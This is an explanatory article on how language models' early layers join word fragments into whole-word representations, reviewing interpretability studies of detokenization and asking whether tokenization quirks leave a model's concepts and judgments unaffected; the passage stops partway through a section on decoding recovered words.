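# Early-layer detokenization and whether token quirks leave a language model's concepts unaffected

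## Tokens, transformer layers and the claim under test

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may each be a whole word, part of a word or a few bytes. Many words span several tokens. Researchers have found that the network's early layers combine these tokens into one representation of the whole word, a process they call detokenization.

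The finding is relevant to errors that models sometimes make because of how a text is split into tokens, regardless of what it says. If early layers combine the tokens into words, the problems caused by the split may also be confined to layers near the input, leaving the concepts, judgments and values handled by deeper layers unaffected. Parts of this argument have good evidence, but others seem plausible mainly because they are associated with the well-supported parts. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how tokens and transformer layers work.

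### How a word becomes tokens

Most current models get their vocabulary from a variant of byte-pair encoding. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted the method from data compression. Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and looked up any other word in a dictionary.

The procedure starts with single characters and a mark for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. In a toy example with the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the first merge joins "r" to the end mark, the next two build "lo" and then "low", and the fourth joins "e" to the final "r". To split "lower", which was not among the four words, the procedure breaks it into characters and applies the merges in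 the order it learned them, which produces "low" and "er". The designer chooses only the number of merges, and Sennrich and colleagues used as many as 89,500.

"Low" plus "er" looks like a linguist's analysis, but the algorithm splits words based on frequency, not roots and endings, and many of its splits don't correspond to units of meaning. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Another model may split it differently.

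A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one way, called the canonical tokenization. Its vocabulary usually allows other splits, which are called non-canonical. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) uses the example of "table", which can be a single token or the pair "ta" and "ble". The word is the same either way, but the network receives different inputs. Researchers feed non-canonical splits to models to change the tokens while holding the text fixed.

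### What a transformer does with them

Nearly all of these models are transformers. The network first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector called its embedding. A stack of layers then revises the vector at each position. Llama 2-7B, the model in Busigin and Pinter's main experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: it takes a weighted mixture of what stands at the current position and earlier ones, and adds the result to the current vector. The MLP, which some papers call the feedforward network, transforms the vector at a single position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions, which *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) compresses into one line:

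x(i, l) = x(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here x(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds. Attention takes the previous layer's output vectors as input. The MLP takes x(i, l − 1) + a(i, l), which includes what attention has just added. The formula leaves out a rescaling step before attention and another before the MLP. The running vector at a position is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

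In this design, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. If "table" is split into "ta" and "ble", the position of "ta" receives no information from "ble", so the model can combine them into the whole word only at the position of "ble" or later. Later positions can still draw on the position of "ta" in any layer, but that position represents only a fragment of the word.

The last hidden state is the original embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added since, so the embedding of "ble" does not drop out by itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer deletes it by writing its negative. They saw hints that some components do this.

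### Probing, the logit lens and activation patching

A hidden state is a long list of unlabeled numbers, so researchers need ways to find out what it contains. In probing, they record hidden states for many inputs and train a small classifier to predict some property from them, such as a word's part of speech. If the classifier succeeds, the hidden states contain information about that property, but Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that the model may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the probing work of the late 2010s produced a rich catalogue of what model activations contain but left open what one may conclude from it.

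The logit lens applies a model's own output matrix to a hidden state from the middle of the network and lists the highest-scoring tokens, as if that layer were the last. It needs no extra classifier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, which reported that after GPT-2's first layer, the top-scoring tokens almost never resembled the input token. An addendum qualified this finding. By a different measure, the input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands among some 50,000 candidates, which is low but well above chance. Lincroft and colleagues warn more generally that the top token at one layer may lose its place at the next, and that information the model uses later may never appear in the list.

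Activation patching tests what causes a model's output. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". A researcher saves one internal activation from the first prompt, then runs the second and substitutes the saved activation at the same layer and position. If the model answers "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts; if it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. Researchers often score the result by a logit difference, which *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) defines as the score of the correct answer minus that of a competing one. A single swap proves little, so serious studies repeat it across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts.

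### Token quirks and why they worry people

A token quirk is a behaviour that depends on how a text is split into tokens rather than on its meaning. When Busigin and Pinter split the word "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2-7B predicted much the same continuations as for the intact word, including "technology". They also split it into "advance" and "d". This split follows English grammar, unlike the first, but the model then predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

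Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, found a token quirk in models' output. They asked open models to replace certain words in news articles, over more than 11,000 trials. In some, the model produced new tokens that spelled the old word, such as "un", "bel" and "ievable" in place of the single token "unbelievable". They call these phantom edits and argue that the models mistook a change of tokens for a change of word. They may be right, but a model that failed to edit and copied the word with a different token split would produce the same output. They also argue that the failures do not come from gaps in knowledge, which is close to the view that such quirks are peripheral.

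Quirks like these matter in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. One hopeful argument is that models, because they learn from human writing, may acquire concepts close to human ones and, with them, some grasp of what people value. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, supply a mechanism for how models could have concepts. On their account, a model has a concept when it has a feature, a direction in its internal space, that unites many different appearances of one thing. Their main example is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under various descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. None of this is evidence that models also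 grasp human values.

Errors that people don't make look like evidence against the hope. Someone who understands "advanced" still understands it when a line is drawn before the "d". *SyntaxBench* (2026) offers another case, from tasks such as counting the letters in a string. Most of its 197 comparisons between English words and random strings showed no significant difference, but in 23 of the 25 that did, the models did better on the random strings. *SyntaxBench* attributes this to English having more letters per token. A sceptic may say that if models are this unlike people at the surface, the resemblance elsewhere could be shallow too.

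### The reply from competence and performance

One reply is that the errors are real but peripheral. This reply draws philosophical support from the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky introduced to cognitive science. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material but freezes in the exam has the competence and fails to perform. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of concluding that a model must lack a capacity because it failed, when some other factor may have caused the failure.

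They illustrate it with a dispute over letter puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell reordered the alphabet in a set of analogy problems, found that models did worse, and inferred that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without tools, and that this explained the drop. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that researchers apply a double standard, since they routinely discount slips by human subjects.

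Millière and Rathkopf do not name tokenization as a side factor, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that cites them on this bias, lists it with prompt format and context length. Tokenization fits less well as a side factor under Millière and Rathkopf's own criterion, which is whether the cause of a failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. Models have to join tokens on nearly every input, and Busigin and Pinter call this process a prerequisite for coherent later processing. By that criterion, a failed join is a fault in the parts that explain the model's successes. Someone who still considers tokenization a side factor can reply that eyes also take part in every successful act of reading, and that people do not infer from poor eyesight that someone fails to understand words.

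That comparison with perception is the popular form of the peripheral view. A model receives vocabulary entries where a person would see letters, so on this view it cannot inspect the letters, just as someone on the telephone cannot see how the speaker spells a name. *TASE* (2025), a benchmark of fine-grained language tasks, calls this hypothesis "tokenizer blindness". People averaged about 89% on the benchmark, and the best model of the time, OpenAI's o3, scored about 66%. Those models are several generations old, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. Low scores also would not show that a model lacks spelling information, because a model that has the information but fails to use it would score low too.

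The analogy also has a weakness, because a tokenizer is in place from the start of training, whereas a smudge on a pair of glasses doesn't change what the wearer has already learned. A closer comparison may be someone who has looked through the same lens since birth, since that kind of limit can shape what a person learns.

Using the reply in alignment raises a further difficulty. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that systems which learned from human text should answer to human standards. They respond that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking but a poor list of requirements, since a model could add numbers by a method no human uses and still be competent at addition. That is reasonable for competence in general, but the hope about alignment depends on models having concepts and values like ours. A capacity that is robust but unlike human ones would meet Millière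 and Rathkopf's standard for competence and do little to support that hope. They write that the most direct way to learn whether a side factor caused a failure is to look inside the model.

### The argument in five premises

The peripheral view appears in the literature mostly in pieces. Put together, the pieces give an argument like this:

1. Early layers join a word's tokens into a representation of the word.
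2. Later layers work from the joined word.
3. Little information about the individual tokens remains beyond that point.
4. What the model learned about a concept in training does not depend on how the tokenizer split the words for it.
5. Tokenization therefore leaves the model's judgments and preferences unaffected.

Published work directly supports the first two points. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan et al., 2024) describes early layers that use local context to turn raw token embeddings into representations of concepts or entities, and treats this process as a core part of how these models work. Busigin and Pinter agree, and add that when this process fails, the model "can lose access to the concept entirely". This fits the peripheral view well because it describes a loss of access to the concept.

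A defender of the third premise can cite work by Feucht and colleagues which, as Busigin and Pinter summarize it, found that the last position of a multi-token word "erases" information about the tokens before it. But the residual stream is additive, so a layer can erase information only by writing something that cancels it, and the earlier fragments keep their own positions. "Little" is also vague here, since a trace too faint to change which word the model has recognized might still change a choice between two nearly equal options.

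Unlike the others, the fourth premise concerns training. A trained model could combine the tokens of every word perfectly and still have learned less about some words because of how they were split in the training text. Some tokens also appear so rarely in training that the model barely learns them. The account in Beckmann and Queloz gives the premise some support, since a feature that responds to a bridge in photographs and in foreign languages seems unlikely to depend on one spelling.

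Models are trained to predict the next token, so the tokenizer also determines their prediction targets. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) varied input and output tokens separately in an experiment on numerical reasoning. Changing the output tokens affected performance, the course of training and the model's internals, while changing the input tokens had hardly any effect. The input result fits the peripheral view, but the output result counts against the idea that tokenization only affects how a model receives text, at least for numbers.

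The "therefore" in the fifth depends on the assumption that tokens can affect a judgment only through the recognized word or the learned concept. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that.

### Where the core begins

A model's core can be separated from its periphery by depth or by direction in the residual stream. Depth is the simpler criterion. The periphery is then the first layers, which turn tokens into words, and the last layers, which select the output token, while the layers between them handle concepts. Separation by direction is possible because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and different kinds of information can occupy different directions at the same position and layer. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and the output matrix mostly involve a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other uses.

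Whether the core is defined by depth or by directions affects what counts as evidence. Suppose a probe recovers the original token boundaries from a hidden state halfway up the network. If the core is defined by depth, token information has entered it. If the core is defined by directions, the information may lie in directions that no concept or judgment uses, and the only way to find out is to change it and see whether the output changes. Defining the core by directions is more faithful to how transformers work, but it is also easier to abuse, because someone who picks the core after seeing which directions the token information avoids has made the claim true by definition. The directions have to be chosen independently of the token information, for instance by searching for what a concept has in common across languages.

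### Three things a quirk might do

Token quirks can cause different kinds of damage, and the argument above is stronger against some than others. In a misreading, the way text is split into tokens activates the wrong concept, or none, but the concepts themselves don't change. An altered concept is a lasting difference in what the model has learned about something, caused by how the words for it were tokenized. An altered judgment is a change in an evaluation, choice or preference that tokenization causes even though the model's interpretation of the input stays the same.

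A hypothetical case shows how a model can misread a word even when its concept of that word is intact. A clinic uses a model to screen drug orders. Its intake program cuts a long patient note into chunks, tokenizes each one separately and joins the tokens into one sequence. One cut falls inside "warfarin", the name of a blood thinner, and the model's early layers fail to combine the fragments. The model finds no blood thinner in the note and approves a high dose of aspirin, which causes a nearly fatal bleed. When a technician later submits the same note uncut, the same model identifies warfarin, explains why aspirin is dangerous with it and rejects the order. The model's concept of warfarin was the same both times, so the clinic should fix the intake program.

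If the model's concept of warfarin were altered, the uncut note would not have helped. The model would recognize warfarin under either split but describe a milder drug than the real one, because of what it had failed to learn in training, and the clinic would need a better model. If its judgment were altered, the model would name warfarin in the cut note and state the danger correctly, but still approve the order. It would reject the same order in the uncut note. A test that records only the decision cannot distinguish altered judgment from a misreading, since in both cases the model approves the order in the cut note and rejects it in the uncut one.

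## How early layers join word fragments

The first premise, that early layers join a word's tokens, came out of work on making neurons easier to interpret. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues altered the MLPs of a family of transformers, hoping that single neurons would respond to things a person could name. A neuron is one of the numbers an MLP computes between its input and its output. In the early layers they found neurons that respond to a word at its last token. One fired on "ing" when it followed "Trend". Another responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian", as Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues recount in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025). Elhage and colleagues called this de-tokenization. Near the output they found neurons that do the reverse and turn words back into tokens. For example,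 one fires on "st" and raises the probability of "rag" when the model is writing "stragglers".

They called this picture of the layers very preliminary, and they later became more doubtful of their habit of judging a neuron by the texts that activate it most strongly. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) showed why that habit misleads in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They searched Pythia, a family of open models, for neurons that respond to any of 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. Many single neurons distinguished a compound from its parts almost perfectly. But on a larger body of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. For example, one that responded to "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven".

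Summing three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly every other combination. Each neuron also responds to some wrong phrases, but these differ from neuron to neuron, and only the right phrase activates all three. Since only one sequence of words can end at a given position, the same neurons can help detect many phrases with little confusion, and a layer can recognize far more phrases than it has neurons. An ordinary model therefore probably has no single "Libertarian" neuron. The joined word is a pattern across many neurons, which can be more or less complete.

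### What the attention weights of GPT-2 contain

An MLP processes each position separately, so attention must first bring in information from the earlier fragments. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the vector at every position so far into a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head passes to the current position.

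Several groups have found attention heads that seem to join word fragments. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) reported "subword merging heads" among the most important heads in the lower layers, and *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) described one in Pythia 2.8B that moves information from a word's earlier tokens to its final one. *From Tokens to Words* found that a word's last token attended strongly to the preceding token in the first two or three layers, after which this attention fell by as much as 90%.

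Kamoda and colleagues looked for the same thing without running a model at all. They took the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 heads in its first layer. The vector that enters this layer is a token embedding e plus a position embedding p, so the score a head gives to an earlier position j from the current position i is

score(i, j) = (e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) + b (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / σ_j

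W is the head's learned matrix for comparing two positions, b is a learned bias, and the σ's come from the rescaling step before attention. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, e_i W e_jᵀ divided by the σ's, depends on the two tokens and very little on their positions, and it can be computed for every pair in the vocabulary.

When the current token was "iens", "sap" had the highest affinity of all 50,257 tokens in two of the heads (as in "sapiens"), and "Al" came second in one of those (as in "Aliens"). The top match for "tarian" was "Liber", and for "yo" it was "Tok". To check that these were not lucky picks, Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's affinities predict which pairs of tokens are common in a large collection of web text. They measured this with AUROC, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The best head averaged 0.88, while several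 others scored below 0.5. Two of the remaining terms depend on position, and together they favour nearby tokens. Some first-layer heads are therefore built to attend to tokens that are both nearby and commonly paired with the current one.

The best head also linked "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", and "chloride" to "aluminum", so its weights record which tokens go together, whether or not they belong to one word. A word that is already a single token does not need to be combined with its neighbour, and Kamoda and colleagues leave open how the model switches the mechanism off in that case. The weights also show only what a head tends to fetch, so finding out how the network uses it requires an experiment on a running model.

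### Splitting words on purpose

Busigin and Pinter ran that experiment, most fully on Llama 2-7B. They collected 8,933 English words that its tokenizer encodes as one token and gave the model each word twice, once whole and once in pieces, each time with only the start-of-text marker before it. If the early layers join the pieces properly, the hidden state at the last piece should come to resemble the hidden state of the whole word.

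They call the degree of resemblance canonicity. With u as the hidden state at the last piece and v as that of the whole word, both taken one layer before the end of the network, it is the cosine of the angle between them:

canonicity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The researchers stopped before the last layer because it changes the vector for choosing the next token.

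To test whether canonicity tracks what the model does, the researchers ranked all the two-piece splits by it and compared the model's predictions after each split with those after the whole word. The most likely next token was the same in 78% of cases in the top fifth, where canonicity averaged 0.97, and in 24% in the bottom fifth, where it averaged 0.65. Even for well-joined words, the most likely token differed about one time in five, but the probabilities as a whole differed little, and many of these disagreements may be two almost equally likely tokens switching ranks.

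The fragments "ad" plus "vanced" behave like the whole word "advanced", but after "advance" plus "d", the model continues the "d" as a new word. Similarly, "sh" plus "own" behaves like "shown", but after "show" plus "n", the model continues with "ights". "Med" plus "ian" behaves like "median", but after "media" plus "n", the model continues with "ation".

The split that keeps the stem "advance" whole may be harder to join because the remaining "d" could belong to many words, and "advance" is already complete without it. The piece "vanced" nearly identifies the word by itself, since hardly any English word other than "advanced" ends that way. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why "g" plus "ender" had a canonicity of 0.98 and "ge" plus "nder" only 0.36, since "nder" is not an obviously poorer clue than "ender".

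### Separating attention from the MLP

To find which parts of the network join word fragments, Busigin and Pinter paired splits that the model joins successfully with splits that it doesn't. For example, "po" plus "or" ends up close to "poor", with a canonicity of 0.91, while "err" plus "or" ends up far from "error", at 0.48. They built 6,409 pairs like this one, which share the last token, and 6,254 that share the first, such as "folder" and "food", each split after "fo".

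Then they used activation patching. In the run on "err" plus "or", they replaced one component's output at the position of "or" with the output from the run on "po" plus "or", and let the run finish. If the final state now resembled "poor", the component had carried what distinguishes the two words. They scored this as the fraction of the gap that the patch closed:

fraction closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

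Each term is a similarity to the whole word from the successful run, here "poor". In one check, the average similarity was 0.44 for the failed splits, 0.91 for the successful ones and 0.69 after the patch. The patch therefore closed 0.25 / 0.47, or 53%, of the gap between failed and successful splits.

Patching the attention output of Layer 1 (the second layer, since layers count from zero) had that effect. Earlier patches had no effect, and no other single component at any layer had as large an effect. The patch also changed the model's predictions. The share of runs whose top prediction matched that of the successful word rose from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for the successful splits. A patch from an unrelated word gave 3.9%.

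The pairs separate the roles of attention and the MLP because the MLP has access only to its own position. When "or" is the second token in both runs, the MLP there starts from the same token, so any difference must come through attention from "po" or "err". When "fo" is the first token in both runs, attention has the same fragment to draw on, so the difference should come from how the network processes the second token. But the second token also supplies the query and could change what attention picks up, so Busigin and Pinter compared the Layer 1 attention outputs. They found an average cosine similarity of 0.95 within pairs that shared a first token, compared with 0.74 between words with different first tokens.

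| Component patched in Layer 1 | First tokens differ ("po/or", "err/or") | First tokens match ("folder", "food") |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 53% of the gap closed | 1% |
| MLP | less than when first tokens match | 53% |

Attention carries information specific to the first fragment, and the MLP combines it with the second. The evidence is clearer for attention than for the MLP. When the second fragments differ, the MLP's output may contain a lot of information about the second fragment alone. Patching that output would transfer this information along with any joined word, and later layers could then combine it with "fo".

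To test whether early attention matters equally for any pair of tokens, Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that works for both kinds of input, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences and 50.8% for split words. Layer 1 attention also contributes in ordinary text, but it contributes about eight times as much when tokens have to be joined into a word.

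*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result from a different method. The researchers fed three newer models text as single characters. When they blocked attention among the characters of each original token in the first five layers, the models recovered fewer of those tokens.

### A small push and a graded response

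Most of the attention effect in Llama 2-7B comes from three heads. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three at once closed 39%, well above the sum of 24%, so the heads reinforce one another. The effect travels through the values at the first position. Swapping queries, keys or attention patterns made almost no difference.

These heads add only a weak signal of the whole word. Their outputs have an average cosine of 0.053 with the whole word's embedding, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so the signal is stronger than chance but still far from the word's embedding. Even so, its strength predicts moderately well whether the model will recover a split word. Attention adds a small component that depends on the first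 fragment, and later steps complete the representation of a word such as "poor".

Busigin and Pinter tested the Layer 1 MLP's role in joining fragments by multiplying its output by factors between 0 and 4. At 0, which removes the output, canonicity in successful splits fell from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop from removing any one MLP. As the factor rose to 1, canonicity climbed smoothly back to 0.95, and beyond 1 it declined. They conclude that the MLP composes the word continuously rather than looking up a stored entry once the right fragments are present.

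The smooth curve fits their account, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. If the MLP did look up a stored vector for "poor", halving its output would add half of that vector, and canonicity could still change gradually. The test shows that later layers respond gradually to the MLP's output. Testing whether the MLP itself works gradually would require varying its input, for instance by weakening the signal from attention step by step. The graded response matters more to the peripheral view than the dispute about lookup does, because it means that a word can be partly joined.

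### Longer words

Words split into more pieces take more layers to join, but the number of layers doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pieces. In Llama 2-7B, the hidden state at the last position carried enough information to close 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words, Layer 5 for three-piece words and Layer 6 for six-piece words. The paired words differed only in their first piece, as "ant", "ic", "ipa", "tion" differs from "part", "ic", "ipa", "tion". When three-piece words differed in the middle piece instead, Layer 3 was enough, so the number of layers also depends on how far the information has to travel.

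Some information about the first token reaches the last position in stages, through the middle positions. Busigin and Pinter took a successful run and replaced the hidden states at the middle positions with those from the failed run. The middle tokens are the same in both words, so the states can differ only by what they have picked up from the first token. The replacement damaged the result at the last position, which means the middle positions had been passing that information on. In words of five tokens, each middle position passed it on within a window of two or three layers, about one layer later than the position before it. Corrupting all the middle positions together lowered canonicity by up to 9% in words of three tokens and 21% in words of five. The joint damage was larger than the sum of the separate damages, so when one position is corrupted, the others partly compensate.

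Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, saw something similar in words that the tokenizer normally splits. They copied hidden states, mainly from the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word, and checked what it wrote. The tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model wrote "Lay" when given the first-layer state at "ay", and the full name when given the fifth-layer state at "la". They found this gradual merging in several languages, including English and Gujarati. Their method shows that a state holds enough information to name the word, but not how much attention and the MLP each contributed. The results make it unlikely that joining is limited to English or to words split artificially for an experiment.

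### Twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated their tests on twelve models from eight families, with between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. In all of them, attention first brings over information from the earlier fragment, and an MLP then combines it in the same layers or shortly after. The number of layers this takes varies with how the model represents word order.

Attention by itself doesn't account for token order, so designers have to supply it. Older models such as GPT-2 add a learned vector for each absolute position. Rotary encoding, which Llama 2 uses, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that the match between them reflects the distance between the tokens. ALiBi lowers the attention score in proportion to distance. The table gives the layer at which the last position carried enough to close 80% of the gap.

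| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | Layers 1–3 | Layers 2–5 | Layers 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | Layers 5–10 | Layers 8–14 | Layers 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter summarize the contrast as 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 for models with learned positions. The models don't divide this way by size, depth, tokenizer or training text. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus, but GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, joins two pieces by Layer 1, while GPT-Neo takes until Layer 5.

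Their explanation is that a rotary head can identify the preceding token immediately, while a model with learned positions must first compute which token that is. They have not tested this. Kamoda and colleagues found that the first layer of GPT-2 already favours nearby tokens, so the delay can't come from a total lack of information about distance. However, a general preference for nearby tokens is less precise than picking out the one just before. None of these studies trained the same model with both encodings, and with only twelve models, some other difference between them could explain the delay.

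The vectors also behave differently across model families. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) added the vectors of two fragments and tested whether the sum, after a single rotation fitted for all words, was closest to the vector of the correct whole word. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse it often was, even when the model had processed each fragment separately. In two Llama 3 models, this worked beyond the embedding layer only when the model had processed the fragments together. The sums can work without the models computing them, so the result doesn't count against a two-stage mechanism, but it is a reason not to assume that details from Llama 2-7B, such as the weak contribution from three heads, apply to other models.

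### Predicting a failed join

If the early layers decide whether a join succeeds, their hidden states should reveal the outcome long before the model produces any text. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a very simple probe. They averaged the hidden states of the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, did the same for the lowest fifth, and took the direction from the second average to the first:

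d = (μ_successful − μ_failed) / ‖μ_successful − μ_failed‖

A new split's score is how far its hidden state extends along d. In Llama 2-7B at Layer 2, this score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94. For split words inside Wikipedia sentences, a probe fitted to such sentences reached 0.97, and the probe fitted to isolated words still reached 0.91 on words not used to fit it. Across the twelve models, AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

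These figures somewhat overstate how well the probe works, since the test leaves out the middle 60% of splits, where the outcome is least clear. Another limitation is that the probe predicts low canonicity, which often but not always comes with a wrong continuation. Even so, a warning at Layer 2 of 32 could be useful, because a system could flag a badly joined word and tokenize the text again before the model answers.

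### How far the first premise holds

The method compares a split word with its intact form, so it covers only words that exist as single tokens. These are mostly common words, which a tokenizer would normally leave whole. Rare words, technical terms and names, which models do receive in pieces, have no single-token form to compare with. The failures therefore can't be used to estimate how often joining fails in normal use. It might fail less often there, because the usual pieces of a name appeared together in training, or more often, because the name appeared only a few times. The pairs also consist of splits with very different outcomes, which helps locate a mechanism but makes them a poor guide to how a typical split turns out.

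The causal experiments are also limited to English, and other languages can depend far more on joining. Mehta and colleagues found that Qwen3's tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for text in Odia, a language of eastern India, as for the same content in English. Busigin and Pinter tested words split into at most six pieces.

Finally, canonicity measures whether the model's internal state for a split word matches its state for the whole word. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a model might represent the split word perfectly well in a different state, so some of the failures they count may not be failures of understanding. This can hardly explain "advance" plus "d", where the model goes on to write "draft".

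The first premise accurately describes what early layers do. They join word fragments through a causal mechanism that recurs across a dozen models, and in most current designs this is well under way within a few layers. But the process can fail, which the premise as usually stated leaves out. The failures look like misreadings, since the same model handles "advanced" without trouble when the word is not split. A misreading that begins in Layer 1 also affects later layers. In the failed splits, the hidden state was still far from the intended word one layer before the end, so some thirty further layers had processed the misreading without correcting it.

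## Whether later layers use the recovered word

The second premise is that later layers work from the joined word. To test it, researchers must show that they can decode the word from a hidden state and that the model's later computation depends on it. As with probing, decoding the word doesn't show that the model uses it. Most published evidence concerns decoding, and the smaller body of work on dependence is harder to interpret.

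### Telling words from nonwords

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether Llama 2-7B's hidden states differ between real words and meaningless strings of tokens. They took 10,000 English words from a large collection of old books. The tokenizer splits 90% of these words into two or three tokens. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among the words while preserving their usual positions, so that "ing" still tended to come at the end. A classifier then labelled each test item as a word or nonword according to the four training items whose hidden states at the last token were closest to its own.

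The classifier did little better than chance in the first few layers. Its accuracy climbed between Layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% at Layer 13. The model might simply have picked up which tokens often occur together, so the researchers repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words. Accuracy there reached only 61%, and they concluded that the signal comes from a complete word. The comparison is slightly biased against the co-occurrence explanation, because the last token has one more token before it, which gives more evidence of a familiar sequence.

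The classifier mistook "Unitarianism" for a nonword and "nonwith" for a word. The hidden states may therefore reflect how familiar or word-like a string is, without sharply separating words from nonwords.

### Decoding the word itself

Kaplan and colleagues next tried to identify the word the model had assembled from its pieces. They split single-token words at random, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and gave the model each split word after the 100 tokens that preceded it in a Wikipedia article. They then used a variant of the logit lens for identifying the current word instead of the next one, in which they compared the hidden state with the input embeddings and checked whether the closest was that of the original word.

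At Layer 15 the top match was the original word in more than 80% of cases, and 93% of the words were the top match in at least one layer. Words with a typing error were matched to the correct spelling less often, about 40% of the time at the best layer. One example is "develoment", which the tokenizer splits into "de", "vel" and "oment". A typing error changes the text as well as the tokens, so it isn't strictly a token quirk, but the result does mean that the early layers can sometimes arrive at the right word from the wrong pieces.

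This method can't work for words that the tokenizer always splits, because the embedding table has no entry for them. For these words, the researchers used Patchscopes, the technique behind the "Layla" result, to have the model itself put a hidden state into words. For example, the model receives "unhappiness" as "un", "h" and "appiness". The researchers saved the hidden state at "appiness" after a given layer and used it to replace the embedding of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". The test succeeded if the model wrote out all the tokens of "unhappiness".

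With vectors from Layers 5 to 7, the model produced the correct word for up to 64% of words. For 22.6% of words, no layer's vector worked. A success is good evidence that the vector identifies the word, because the model has to produce several tokens from one vector of a kind it never received as input during training. A failure could mean that the early layers didn't join the word, or that they joined it in a form the first layer can't process as input. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the missing words are absent from the model's internal vocabulary. In a related test, they decoded 73% of split words from Wikipedia, 58% from biomedical abstracts and only 16% from Arabic Wikipedia.

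Mehta and colleagues extended the method to parts of words. They concluded from cases like "Layla" that the internal vocabulary is compositional, with prefixes as steps toward whole words. They count an item as recovered if the attempt works at any layer, which allows dozens of attempts per item in a deep model. A long word is still unlikely to appear by chance, but a success rate defined this way is weak evidence of how easily the word can be recovered from a typical layer.

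### Why the word seems to appear at different depths

Studies differ on when Llama 2-7B recovers the word, mostly because their methods count different things as success. Busigin and Pinter put the recovery at Layer 2 for words split into two pieces, while Kaplan and colleagues put it anywhere from Layer 5 to Layer 15.

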